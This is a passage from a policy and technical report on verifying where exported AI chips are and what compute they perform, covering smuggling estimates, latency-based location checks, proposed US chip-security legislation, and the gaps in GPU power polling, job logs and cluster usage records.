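Trade records also miss a lot. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced $13.4 million worth of restricted NVIDIA GPUs along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The alleged diversions in the New York case were worth 38 times as much and took place over about three weeks. C4ADS (2026) also found that universities had acquired restricted chips, a route that a count of commercial resellers could miss.

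Serial numbers could provide a better estimate of the detection rate. If investigators obtained a random sample of 200 smuggled chips in China and found that 50 came from known cases, the known cases would cover about a quarter of the total. Nobody has such a sample. Epoch AI could not even determine how many of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in 2025 came from the New York case.

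### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A chip that can prove its location would make a register harder to falsify. In the most widely discussed method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in an identity check, and measures how long the reply takes. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

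Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the verifier's request was sent, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight and the network equipment and the chip take time to respond. If the signal might travel over a private radio link, the verifier should use the speed of light in air, which is about 50% faster, and allow 1,500 km.

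If the server is in Singapore, either limit rules out China, since the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. A reply after 25 milliseconds would not rule out China, because a circle of 2,500 km includes Hainan. The verifier could then try servers in other cities, as the chip has to be inside all of the circles. The method is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could make a chip fail even if it is where its owner says it is.

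An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that added delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would look suspicious. The check works only while the secret key stays inside the chip.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared several ways of locating chips and concluded that methods based on signal delay appeared the most promising. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET found that the two best methods were these signals and physical inspections. They found signals more cost-effective but favour adding a small number of inspections. The New York case suggests that these inspections should not depend on labels and paperwork. One way to strengthen them would be to get a signed reply from each installed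 chip.

A complete record needs more than the location of each chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as three separate things to verify. A chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in China rents it over the internet. New Commerce Department rules on this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

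### When a chip does not answer

A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet to stop its replies instead of faking its location. But a chip may also fail to reply for ordinary reasons, such as being switched off, broken, in storage, or on a network the owner has isolated for security. In the hypothetical hall of servers, 24 chips were switched off for repair and 16 were in the storeroom, so 40 of the 1,032 chips on site would not have replied even though no one had done anything wrong.

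Epoch AI estimates that 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold worldwide by the end of 2025 had not yet started work. Even 4 million is about six times its median estimate of the total smuggled into China by then. A verifier who treated every chip with no recorded activity as smuggled would therefore usually be wrong.

A chip that is switched off does no computing, so no compute goes unrecorded while it is off, but confirming that it is off is hard. An electricity meter could help at a site the verifier can reach, and an inspector could switch the chip on and have it sign a number. Neither check is possible if the chip has left the country.

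Grunewald and Fist propose that buyers verify each chip's location within a month of shipping and regularly afterwards, and that chip companies investigate whenever a notable batch goes missing. If a buyer misses a deadline, the verifier at least has the serial numbers of the unverified chips and the last owner of each. The alleged shipments worth $510 million took about three weeks, so a monthly check could have come after all of them had left. At Epoch AI's average price for that case, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, which can supply 11.5 million chip-hours a month.

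### NVIDIA's own software

NVIDIA announced a system of this kind in December 2025 and now calls it Fleet Intelligence. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends telemetry (measurements the machines report about themselves) to NVIDIA's cloud. The system estimates a GPU's location partly from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware. It can't switch a GPU off. The main objection in Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* is that installation was voluntary, so smugglers could decline.

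In November 2026, NVIDIA began to make the location-check system compulsory for some customers, starting with cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will continue physical inspections. The system covers less than 2% of the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that NVIDIA had shipped outside China by October 2025.

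The protection is also weaker for older chips. TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence works with NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, which appear in all three prosecutions, are Hopper chips. NVIDIA has not said when the new requirement will take effect or how it will check locations during audits.

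### The two bills

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on every advanced AI chip exported from the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, with a six-month deadline for location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). This version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or periodic on-site audits. It would not require location tracking or a remote off switch. Companies would also have to report credible signs of diversion to the department, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

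Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. The bill had changed little and was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, people who report illegal exports would receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, and the BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill could help trace chips that never respond to a location check, because an employee may know where they went. It was not among the three chip measures that Eastland lists as part of the defence package.

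### The dispute over tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review*. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence than Foster's account that tracking is feasible when the customer cooperates. No one has tested how well it would work against an owner who wants to hide chips.

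Some of the resistance was about whether tracking was needed. Huang once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputes this, and the later guilty pleas make his claim hard to defend.

Customers may also fear that a tracking feature could expose their data or let somebody disable their chips. Grunewald and Fist reply that a delay check reveals only a rough location and runs only when the owner chooses. This argument addresses the worry about data better for a check that simply exchanges signed numbers than for Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on how busy each GPU is.

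Other critics think the bill requires too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Commerce Department could choose inspections instead of signals, and that the inspections need only be "periodic", not random. An owner with advance notice could move evidence before the auditors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about notice is practical, and the alleged deception of inspectors in the New York case supports it. The department could address this in its own rules by requiring unannounced visits and signed replies.

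Foster wants to go further and plans a bill that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. A chip's failure to report would then matter less, because a chip without a valid licence would not work properly. The drawback would be remote control over customers' hardware, which NVIDIA left out of Fleet Intelligence and which the committee's version of the Chip Security Act does not require.

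## How polling and event-based monitoring lose information

Location checks show where a chip is, but monitoring software records what it did. In polling, a program reads a state or counter at set intervals, such as a chip's power draw every 30 seconds. In event-based monitoring, a program records a message each time something happens, such as a job starting or ending. Polling can miss whatever happens between two readings. An event log can lack a job because a message went missing or because the job started before logging began. These gaps can occur even when the cluster's operator is honest.

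### From a sensor to a stored reading

A sensor on the accelerator's circuit board measures power. For NVIDIA's chips, the driver (the software through which the operating system controls the chip) provides the reading through NVML. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, or DCGM, adds counters for individual parts of the chip. A collector on each server polls NVML or DCGM for new values, and a time-series database stores each value with its time and the chip it came from. On NVIDIA's own clusters, Pedersen and colleagues collected DCGM values every 30 seconds with Prometheus, a widely used open-source time-series database.

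Readings in a large AI data centre pass through several stages before they reach a database. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability* describes an agent on every server that groups readings into batches and forwards them to a central gateway. The gateway filters them, may keep only a sample, and passes them through a buffer that protects the databases from sudden bursts. Information can disappear at each stage. The sensor may measure only part of the time, the collector may read it too rarely, the gateway may discard readings on purpose, and an overfull buffer may drop them. Gaps with different causes can look the same in the database.

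### From a job's start to the accounting log

Job events come from the scheduler, the program that assigns work to servers. Slurm is a common scheduler on scientific and AI training clusters. When a Slurm job starts, a central controller tells the chosen servers to launch it and sends a start message to a separate accounting program, which writes to a database. When the job finishes, the controller sends an end message. The completed entry lists the user, servers, number of accelerators, and start and end times. If the accounting program is unreachable, the controller queues its messages, but the queue has a maximum length.

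Kubernetes, which many companies use to run online services, stores the current state of each workload and lets other programs follow the changes. It is not an accounting system, and by default it deletes its event messages after an hour. An operator who wants a permanent record has to copy the messages elsewhere before then.

These entries are close to the job record that compute accounting needs, with two shortcomings. They usually give a number of accelerators instead of serial numbers, so someone has to match each entry to the chip register. They also show what a job reserved, not what it used. A job that reserves eight chips for ten hours gets the same entry whether its program runs the whole time or hangs after a minute and leaves the chips idle.

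### Instantaneous readings and cumulative counters

An instantaneous reading describes one moment or a short window, like a car's speedometer, while a cumulative counter keeps a running total, like the odometer. If the collector misses several polls, it permanently loses those instantaneous readings, but the next counter value still includes everything counted in the meantime.

For example, an A100 might draw 77 watts when idle, as *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) reports for one such chip, and 307 watts when training. If the collector polls once a minute, a 20-second job can run between two polls. Both power readings are then 77 watts, which suggests that the chip used about 4,600 joules in that minute. The energy counter rises by about 9,200 joules, so the chip must have been active. But the counter doesn't show what the chip did or when, because a steady 154 watts would have given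 the same total.

Counters can also return to zero. NVML's energy counter gives the total since the driver last loaded, according to *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025). When a counter falls between two polls, Prometheus treats the drop as a reset and counts only the new value, so it loses whatever the chip used between the last poll and the reset. That gap is at most one polling interval if the collector is working. If the collector is down for three days and someone reloads the driver on the third, nearly three days of use can be lost. If the new total passes the old one before the next poll, Prometheus cannot detect the reset. Storing the time of the last driver start with each value would reveal these resets.

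Some counters also restart from zero when they reach the largest number they can hold. The energy counters in Intel's processors can do this within minutes under heavy load, and a collector that polls less often than the counter restarts cannot determine how many restarts it missed.

*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found energy counters on data-centre GPUs but not on the workstation and consumer cards that many academic groups own. Its software records the method behind each energy figure, enters "none" if no method worked, and never accepts zero as a measurement. A verifier would need a similar rule, because storing a failed reading as zero makes a busy chip look switched off.

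### What polling misses

Polling misses a job completely if the job starts after one poll and ends before the next. Let the job last d seconds and the polls be T seconds apart, with d shorter than T. If the job is equally likely to start at any moment in the interval, it escapes only by starting in the first T − d seconds:

probability of missing the job = (T − d) ÷ T = 1 − d/T

A 20-second job polled every 60 seconds escapes if it starts in the first 40 seconds, so the probability is two thirds.

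| Job length | Polled every 30 seconds | Every minute | Every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 83% | 92% | 98% |
| 20 seconds | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1 minute | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 10 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Polling estimates total chip time much better than it lists jobs. If 3,000 separate jobs each use one chip for 20 seconds, they use 60,000 chip-seconds. Polls a minute apart record about 1,000 of the jobs and miss the rest. Counting each recorded job as a full minute still gives about 60,000 chip-seconds, with a typical error of under 3%.

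This works only if the jobs start independently of the polls. If a job starts five seconds after every full minute and the collector polls on the minute, every poll misses it. Randomizing the poll times solves this and also makes it harder for a tenant to fit work between polls.

Jobs longer than the polling interval always appear, but their start and end times are uncertain by up to one interval. Two jobs by the same tenant may also look like one if the break between them is short. Polling each chip once a minute is frequent enough to find large, long-running jobs, and an error of a minute at each end of a month-long training run is negligible. It is not frequent enough to list every job on a cluster that runs many short ones.

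### How accurate the power readings are

The formula assumes that each poll returns the correct value for that moment. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested this on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs of over 25 models. They ran a program that alternated between heavy work and idleness at a controlled rate, and observed how the power readings from nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line monitoring tool, followed the changes. For cards they had physical access to, they also used an external meter that took 5,000 readings a second.

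On the A100, nvidia-smi produced a new value every 100 milliseconds, but each value averaged power over just 25 milliseconds. Power use during the other 75% of the time did not affect the reading. One program ran the same calculation four times within 325 milliseconds, and the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The H100's "instant" reading also averaged over 25 milliseconds, while its default reading averaged over one second. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a central processor, the window was 20 milliseconds, and the "instant" reading, supposedly for the GPU, included the central processor's power.

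These gaps cause little error when the load is steady. But if the load repeats every 100 milliseconds, the measurement window may fall on the same part of the cycle each time. For such a load on the A100, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting short delays, so that the window fell on different parts of the cycle, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%. A text-generating service's load could repeat at this interval, since a model that produces ten tokens a second for each user completes one pass about every 100 milliseconds.

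Yang and colleagues then measured the energy use of nine ordinary programs. The average error was 39% when they ran each program once and used the raw readings, but fell to 5% when they repeated the programs, added delays and discarded readings from the start-up period. Someone monitoring another company's service cannot add delays to it, but a service that runs for weeks provides plenty of repetition.

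The remaining error of about 5% came from the sensors' components and differed from card to card. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, random errors of this size would mostly cancel out, but a 5% bias shared by all the chips could hide the power use of 5,000 of them.

These tests ended with the Hopper generation. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's GPUs still provide about ten new values a second. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compared nvidia-smi with a calibrated meter on a server with four H100s. During training, the nvidia-smi readings jumped between high and falsely low values. The paper links this fault to querying nvidia-smi instead of the underlying library.

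Researchers disagree about whether the energy counter avoids these problems. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* calls it exact for its purpose. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* considers it unreliable without precautions on the A100 and H100, because their sensor covers only a quarter of the running time. That is an inference from Yang and colleagues' tests of power readings, not of the counter, but it is reasonable if the counter adds up values from the same sensor. *MelT* (2026) found that the counter and an estimate from power multiplied by time agreed to within 1%. If both rely on one sensor, they could share the same error, so only an external meter would settle the question.

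Papers also disagree about how to take short measurements. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) favours the counter, because power readings averaged over a second blur short bursts of inference. *Investigating the Impact of Measurement Frequency on Energy Readings* (2026), from MUC.DAI at Munich University of Applied Sciences, reports that the counter often returns old values when software polls it more than ten times a second, and that its behaviour varies between platforms. It recommends adding up power readings unless someone has validated the counter. The disagreement matters less for compute accounting, because a 100-millisecond delay is only 0.3% of a 30-second interval. The counter's total also still includes the energy used when a poll is missed.

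AMD's sensors, like NVIDIA's, can return old values. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) distinguishes how often the sensors update from how often a tool reads them, because reading faster than a sensor updates only returns the same value again. Some Cray supercomputers provide a "freshness" counter next to the energy reading. The collector checks the counter before and after it reads the energy value, and if the counter has changed, the energy reading changed in between.

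External meters don't rely on the chip's own sensor, but Enskat and Wiesner note that such meters require dedicated equipment and are hard to install across a large cluster. Some servers have better meters built in, and *HPC HW POWER MONITORING* describes one system that measures a whole server 1,000 times a second with an uncertainty of 2%. A reading for a whole server also includes its processors, memory and fans, so it can check the sum of the chips' readings but not any one of them. On a server with two Blackwell GPUs, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reads the energy counters of the GPUs and processors ten times a second and the server's management controller once a second. It also compares two separate readings of the processors' power.

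### What "GPU utilization" measures

The most familiar figure on a monitoring screen is "GPU utilization", which NVIDIA's reference page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. The period measured is between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the chip. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of the chip's computing power in use. A small kernel that keeps one of the H100's 132 processing units busy for the whole period gives 100%, the same as a kernel that uses all 132. A kernel that mostly waits for memory also counts as running. A verifier who multiplied utilization by the chip's peak rate could therefore overestimate the number of operations many times over.

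Newer NVML functions provide more detail. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) polled 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University once a minute for four weeks and compared several activity measures with the chips' power use. The utilization figure from nvidia-smi had a correlation of 0.79 with power use, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A version calculated from continuously running counters, which do not miss short bursts, had a correlation of 0.86, and a measure of how busy the individual processing units were had a correlation of 0.95.

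The better measure is a share of clock cycles, not of time, so it can misstate how long a chip was busy. Suppose a chip works for half a second at 1,980 MHz and then idles for half a second at 345 MHz. It was busy for 50% of the time but for 85% of the cycles. After Wassermann and colleagues estimated the clock speeds and corrected for them, the measure differed from NVIDIA's detailed profiling tool by about two percentage points on average, down from 28.

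To estimate operations, Pedersen and colleagues used a counter for the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that perform nearly all the arithmetic in AI models:

share of peak operations ≈ share of cycles with active tensor cores × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the tensor cores are active in half the cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the chip is running at about 40% of its peak. DCGM averages the tensor-core figure over the polling interval, which can be up to 30 seconds, but the clock speed is a single reading. During one steady calculation on an H100, the clock varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz.

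This mattered little over longer periods. In a 50-minute test on NVIDIA's GB200, polling every 30 seconds instead of every second changed the result by at most about 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. On a training run with 6,144 chips, the correlation between the counter estimate and the software's own figures was 0.72 for single moments but 0.98 for averages over whole jobs. Slow polling can therefore be good enough for a monthly total of operations.

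### What event logs miss

A million jobs should produce two million messages, a start and an end for each. If every message has a 0.1% chance of vanishing, independently of the others, a job keeps both with probability 0.999²:

incomplete jobs = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999²) ≈ 2,000

About 999 of these jobs lack only a start, 999 lack only an end, and one lacks both and leaves no trace.

Missing end records can distort usage totals much more than one would expect from these numbers. Suppose each job uses one chip for an hour, and the software treats any job without an end record as still running. Over a 30-day month, each of the 999 jobs then gains about 360 false chip-hours on average, adding about 360,000 to a true total of one million. Slurm has a command that finds jobs the database lists as running but the controller no longer does. It normally sets their end time equal to their start time,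 so they show no use at all, and the large overcount becomes an undercount of 999 chip-hours.

Messages are rarely lost independently. A 43-minute outage also covers 0.1% of a month, and if the system saved no messages during it, about 2,000 would be missing, as before. But if each job lasted five minutes, about 880 jobs would start and end during the outage and leave no trace in the log, compared with one job if the losses were independent.

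An event log can be incomplete even when every message arrives. In the hypothetical 64-chip cluster, the chat service used 24 chips for the whole month. If it keeps running throughout the next 30-day month, that month's log will have no message about it, because the service neither started nor ended then. An account based on that log would leave out 17,280 of the cluster's 46,080 chip-hours, or 37.5%. An analyst can find the service by searching for earlier jobs that have no recorded end, but only if the operator still has the start message. If the operator deletes messages after 14 days, the start message would be gone while the service was still running.

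Polling does not have this problem, because every poll would find the 24 chips busy. Event logs can miss continuous jobs but are good at recording brief ones, which polling can miss.

### Heartbeats, sequence numbers and snapshots

Operators can repair much of this by combining the two methods. A heartbeat is a message that a job or server sends at fixed intervals to confirm that it is still running. A service that sends one heartbeat a minute sends 43,200 in a 30-day month, and at a loss rate of 0.1%, about 43 will go missing. An alarm for each would produce too many false alarms. If losses are independent, the chance of losing three particular heartbeats in a row is one in a billion, so the software can wait for three missing heartbeats before it marks the service as stopped. A failed network connection stops all the heartbeats together, so the software still has to distinguish a broken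 connection from a stopped service.

Sequence numbers show when a message is missing. If message 1,043 arrives after message 1,041, the collector can detect that message 1,042 is missing and request another copy. If no copy exists, the gap still shows how many messages were lost. The loss of the latest message can't be detected until another arrives, but heartbeats limit that delay to a minute. The numbering has to continue when the sender restarts, because starting over could hide a gap.

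A snapshot is a full list of the jobs running at one moment. One taken at the start of the month would include the chat service even if the record lacked its original start message. Snapshots also limit the error from missing end messages. If the scheduler takes one every hour, a finished job can appear to be running for at most another hour, so the 999 missing end messages would add about 500 chip-hours instead of 360,000. But a snapshot is a poll, so it misses short jobs, and the record still needs events for those. Kubernetes similarly lets a program fetch the full list of workloads and then follow the changes, fetching the list again if it falls too far behind.

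A scheduler records only the jobs that pass through it, so chip counters provide a further check. If an engineer starts a program directly on a server, the job log may show the chips as free while their energy counters rise quickly.

None of these repairs reveals a change within a job. When engineers replaced the chat service's model on day 12, its heartbeats would have continued unchanged. The record would show the change only if each heartbeat or snapshot identified the model. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) does something similar on a small scale, storing the model version, software settings and GPU clocks for each measurement period. It also links each summary to the original logs using digests, short codes calculated from a file's contents, and its software stops if a required file no longer matches its digest. A service that recorded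 this information every hour would have 720 entries in a 30-day month, and the new model would appear in the record within an hour. The night-time reinforcement learning work might still go unnoticed if it used the same model and settings.

### Clocks that disagree

An analyst has to match times from different machines to find out which job caused a power reading. A clock that runs slow by 20 parts per million falls behind by 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in a month. Servers normally correct their clocks over the network and stay within milliseconds of each other, but the correction can fail unnoticed on one server. If that server's clock is 52 seconds slow when a chip passes to a new tenant, the first 52 seconds of the new tenant's work will be recorded under the previous tenant. This error hardly affects the record of a month-long job, but it could assign all of a 20-second job to the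 wrong tenant.

Readings can also arrive late even when the clocks are right. Wassermann and colleagues had nvidia-smi report data transfers every 90 seconds while they ran a test that ended at 17:18:58. The transfers should have appeared in the 17:19:36 report but appeared in the 17:21:07 report instead. If another tenant had taken over the chip in between, an analyst might have attributed the transfers to that new tenant. Servers can reduce such errors by measuring each job's duration on a single clock and recording how far that clock is from a common reference.

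### Storage limits and the cost of monitoring

The architecture NVIDIA describes keeps recent data in fast databases for one to two weeks and older data in cheaper storage for months to years. The fast databases alone would not cover a three-month training run. Operators often save space by replacing old readings with averages. A chip that drew 700 watts for half an hour and 100 watts for the next half hour has the same hourly average as one that drew 400 watts throughout. Averaging preserves the total energy but removes the pattern that might have distinguished training from inference.

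Storage is not the main obstacle to keeping more readings. The method in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reads nine NVML values from each chip once a second, without measurably slowing the work. For 100,000 chips, this produces 2.3 trillion values in a 30-day month. At 16 bytes for each value and its timestamp, they would take up 37 terabytes, and databases such as Prometheus can usually compress them to a fraction of that. Storing them is a small expense for a company that owns 100,000 accelerators.

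Reading the values can add more load than storing them. *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025) warns that polling hundreds of devices at once can cause noticeable delays, and runs its monitoring tool separately on each server. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* polled one machine ten times a second and another only once a second, to limit the extra load. The longest gap between readings was 0.18 seconds on the first machine, almost twice the intended interval, and 1.04 seconds on the second. Estimates of what polling could have missed should therefore use the longest actual gap rather than the configured interval.

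More detailed measurement is too slow for continuous use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, which examines each kernel. At that rate, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Software that reports its own operations runs much faster, but every team has to add the reporting to its code. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed NVIDIA's clusters, only about 20% of the workloads included this reporting, and the other 80% of GPU-hours had no MFU figure.

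## What the records of working clusters show

Pedersen and colleagues had no MFU figures for about 80% of the GPU time on NVIDIA's clusters, but the schedulers could still have recorded which job the chips were assigned to. Studies of other working clusters similarly show that operators can usually name the job but are less certain what it was for and how much of its time was productive.

### Four fleets

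*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) studies two clusters that Meta uses for research. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its figures come from 2023 records and are now mainly of historical interest, but it sorts jobs by purpose in unusual detail. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google measures the TPUs it uses for its own work. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) analyses a public trace (a set of job and machine records) from 17 production clusters.

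| Fleet | Size | Period | Records | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 24,000 A100s | 11 months, 2023–2024 | Scheduler logs, health checks | MFU |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 4,704 A100s | March–August 2023 | Scheduler database, program logs, hardware readings every 15 seconds | Clusters that serve users or other research fields |
| Google | "Thousands" of TPUs | Samples, mostly of up to a year | Scheduler and program measurements | Outside customers' work, exact fleet figures |
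| Public trace | 17 clusters | 185 days | Hourly GPU use, start and end times of jobs | Electrical power, calendar dates |

The omissions limit what an outsider can conclude. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs its finished models on a separate cluster, so its published shares cover only model development. The public trace counts days from zero instead of giving dates, so nobody can compare it with a dated record such as an electricity bill.

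### Time without a job

Meta's two clusters had an average utilization of 83% and 85%, which appears to mean the share of chips that jobs were holding. About 24,000 chips over 11 months supply some 193 million chip-hours, and 84% of that is about 162 million. Kokolis and colleagues give the total as "over 150 million", so the number of chips and the job records roughly agree. The other 16%, about 31 million chip-hours, had no job, which is equivalent to about 3,900 chips going without a job for all 11 months.

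Chips can be without a job for innocent reasons, even when users are waiting in a queue. Meta takes a server out of service when it fails a health check. Google leaves some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly. A large job may also have to wait for chips that are close together on the network. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters that found many idle GPUs, but they were scattered across machines, lacked matching processors, or were reserved for particular users.

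A verifier therefore can't treat a 16% gap as a sign of cheating, though a gap that size could hide a substantial project. The log shows only that the scheduler assigned no job to those chips. Power readings can help confirm that the chips were idle. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, about 30% of GPUs were idle and drew around 60 watts each, far below their rated 400 watts.

### Time that a job holds but does not use

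Some chips sit idle while assigned to a job. When the Shanghai researchers profiled a test of a model's programming ability, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time. Checking whether the model's programs worked took another 19%, during which the GPU was idle. The GPU ran the model for only about half of the job's recorded time.

*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) measures this kind of waste on an academic cluster. It separates the energy used by unassigned GPUs from that used by GPUs with a job, then looks for idle periods within the jobs. The cluster's GPUs came from several generations and did not all have the same counters, so the study could measure the wasted energy but not consistently trace it to particular parts of the chip. It also warns that academic clusters run more short jobs and debugging sessions than many commercial ones.

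*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) measured a smaller cluster in finer detail, taking readings every 100 milliseconds for several months on 319 GPUs at a university. In half of the jobs, the chips' processing units were on average less than 5% utilized. The share of chip time these jobs took up can be very different from their share of the job count. At Meta, for example, more than 90% of jobs used less than one full server, but together they took up less than 10% of GPU time.

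The same university study found that the time requested differed drastically from the time used in 80% of jobs. A verifier who received only the operator's advance schedule would therefore have a poor estimate of what the chips later did.

### Google's three-part measure

Google's measure of fleet efficiency, ML Productivity Goodput, separates several of these losses. "Goodput" is the useful part of a system's output. Wongpanich and colleagues calculate it by multiplying three shares:

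ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Scheduling goodput is the share of chip time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. If a training job needs 1,000 chips and one of them is not ready, the time of the other 999 does not count. Runtime goodput is the share of the counted time that produces lasting progress. For training, this means progress saved in a checkpoint, a stored copy of the partly trained model. Program goodput compares the time the work would take at the chip's peak rate with the time it actually took, so it is close to MFU.

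Suppose a fleet has a million chip-hours available, and the three shares are 95%, 90% and 40%. Jobs have all their chips for 950,000 chip-hours and make lasting progress in 855,000 of them. The work completed in that time would take 342,000 chip-hours at peak rate, so goodput is about 34%.

Only the first of these percentages resembles a published figure. Wongpanich and colleagues report a scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size. This figure probably refers to the time set aside for jobs of each size, so it would not account for chips that had no job. By their definition, it should be a share of the fleet's whole capacity, but jobs of several sizes cannot each occupy 95% of the same chips. The company withholds other measurements as proprietary, and the chart comparing runtime goodput for training and inference is based on a "notional" part of the fleet.

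Goodput also leaves out work that a compute account has to include. If a training job crashes 50 minutes after its last checkpoint, those 50 minutes add nothing to runtime goodput, even though the chips performed the operations and used power. An account would have to list the time as lost work, and a verifier would want evidence that the operator had lost the work.

### What "failed" means in a job record

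At Meta, 60% of jobs on the larger cluster finished normally, 24% stopped because the program reported an error, and 10% were interrupted for a higher-priority job. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU time because they were large. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, about 40% of jobs failed. Jobs that finished used only 20–30% of GPU resources, and failed or cancelled jobs used the rest.

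Most of this time was probably not wasted, because a training job that stops can continue from its last checkpoint. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures. If such a job saves a checkpoint every hour, as they assume, each failure loses about half an hour of work, or roughly 6% of its running time. The scheduler would still mark the whole job as failed. European companies may leave failed experiments out of the training compute they report, but they could not use the scheduler's label to decide what to omit, because that would exclude a large amount of successful training.

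The 6% is uncertain because Kokolis and colleagues had no reliable way to measure, across all jobs, how much time went on restarting and saving checkpoints. They instead used values that research teams had mentioned to them. The recorded failure rate also tended to rise when engineers added a new health check, because the check detected a problem that had probably existed before.

Job records may also split one piece of work into many entries. Meta's scheduler stops every job after seven days, so a three-week training run appears as at least three jobs, sometimes with different identifiers. Hardware failures add more entries. One job on 1,024 GPUs restarted 35 times, forcing 548 other jobs off their chips. To find the total for a training run, someone has to work out which entries belong together. The operator can often do this from the job names and the people who submitted them, but an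 outsider who sees only anonymous entries may count one large run as many small ones. Seferis and Fist want cloud companies to detect training runs that are split in much the same way.

### From a job to a purpose

In the public trace of 17 clusters, the field for a job's state contains "Unknown" for almost every group of programs that was using a GPU, so *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* had to use the GPU-hours consumed to determine which groups were active. It matched 47% of 77.8 million periods of execution to separate records of how long jobs had been delayed. The matched periods covered 58.8% of GPU-hours.

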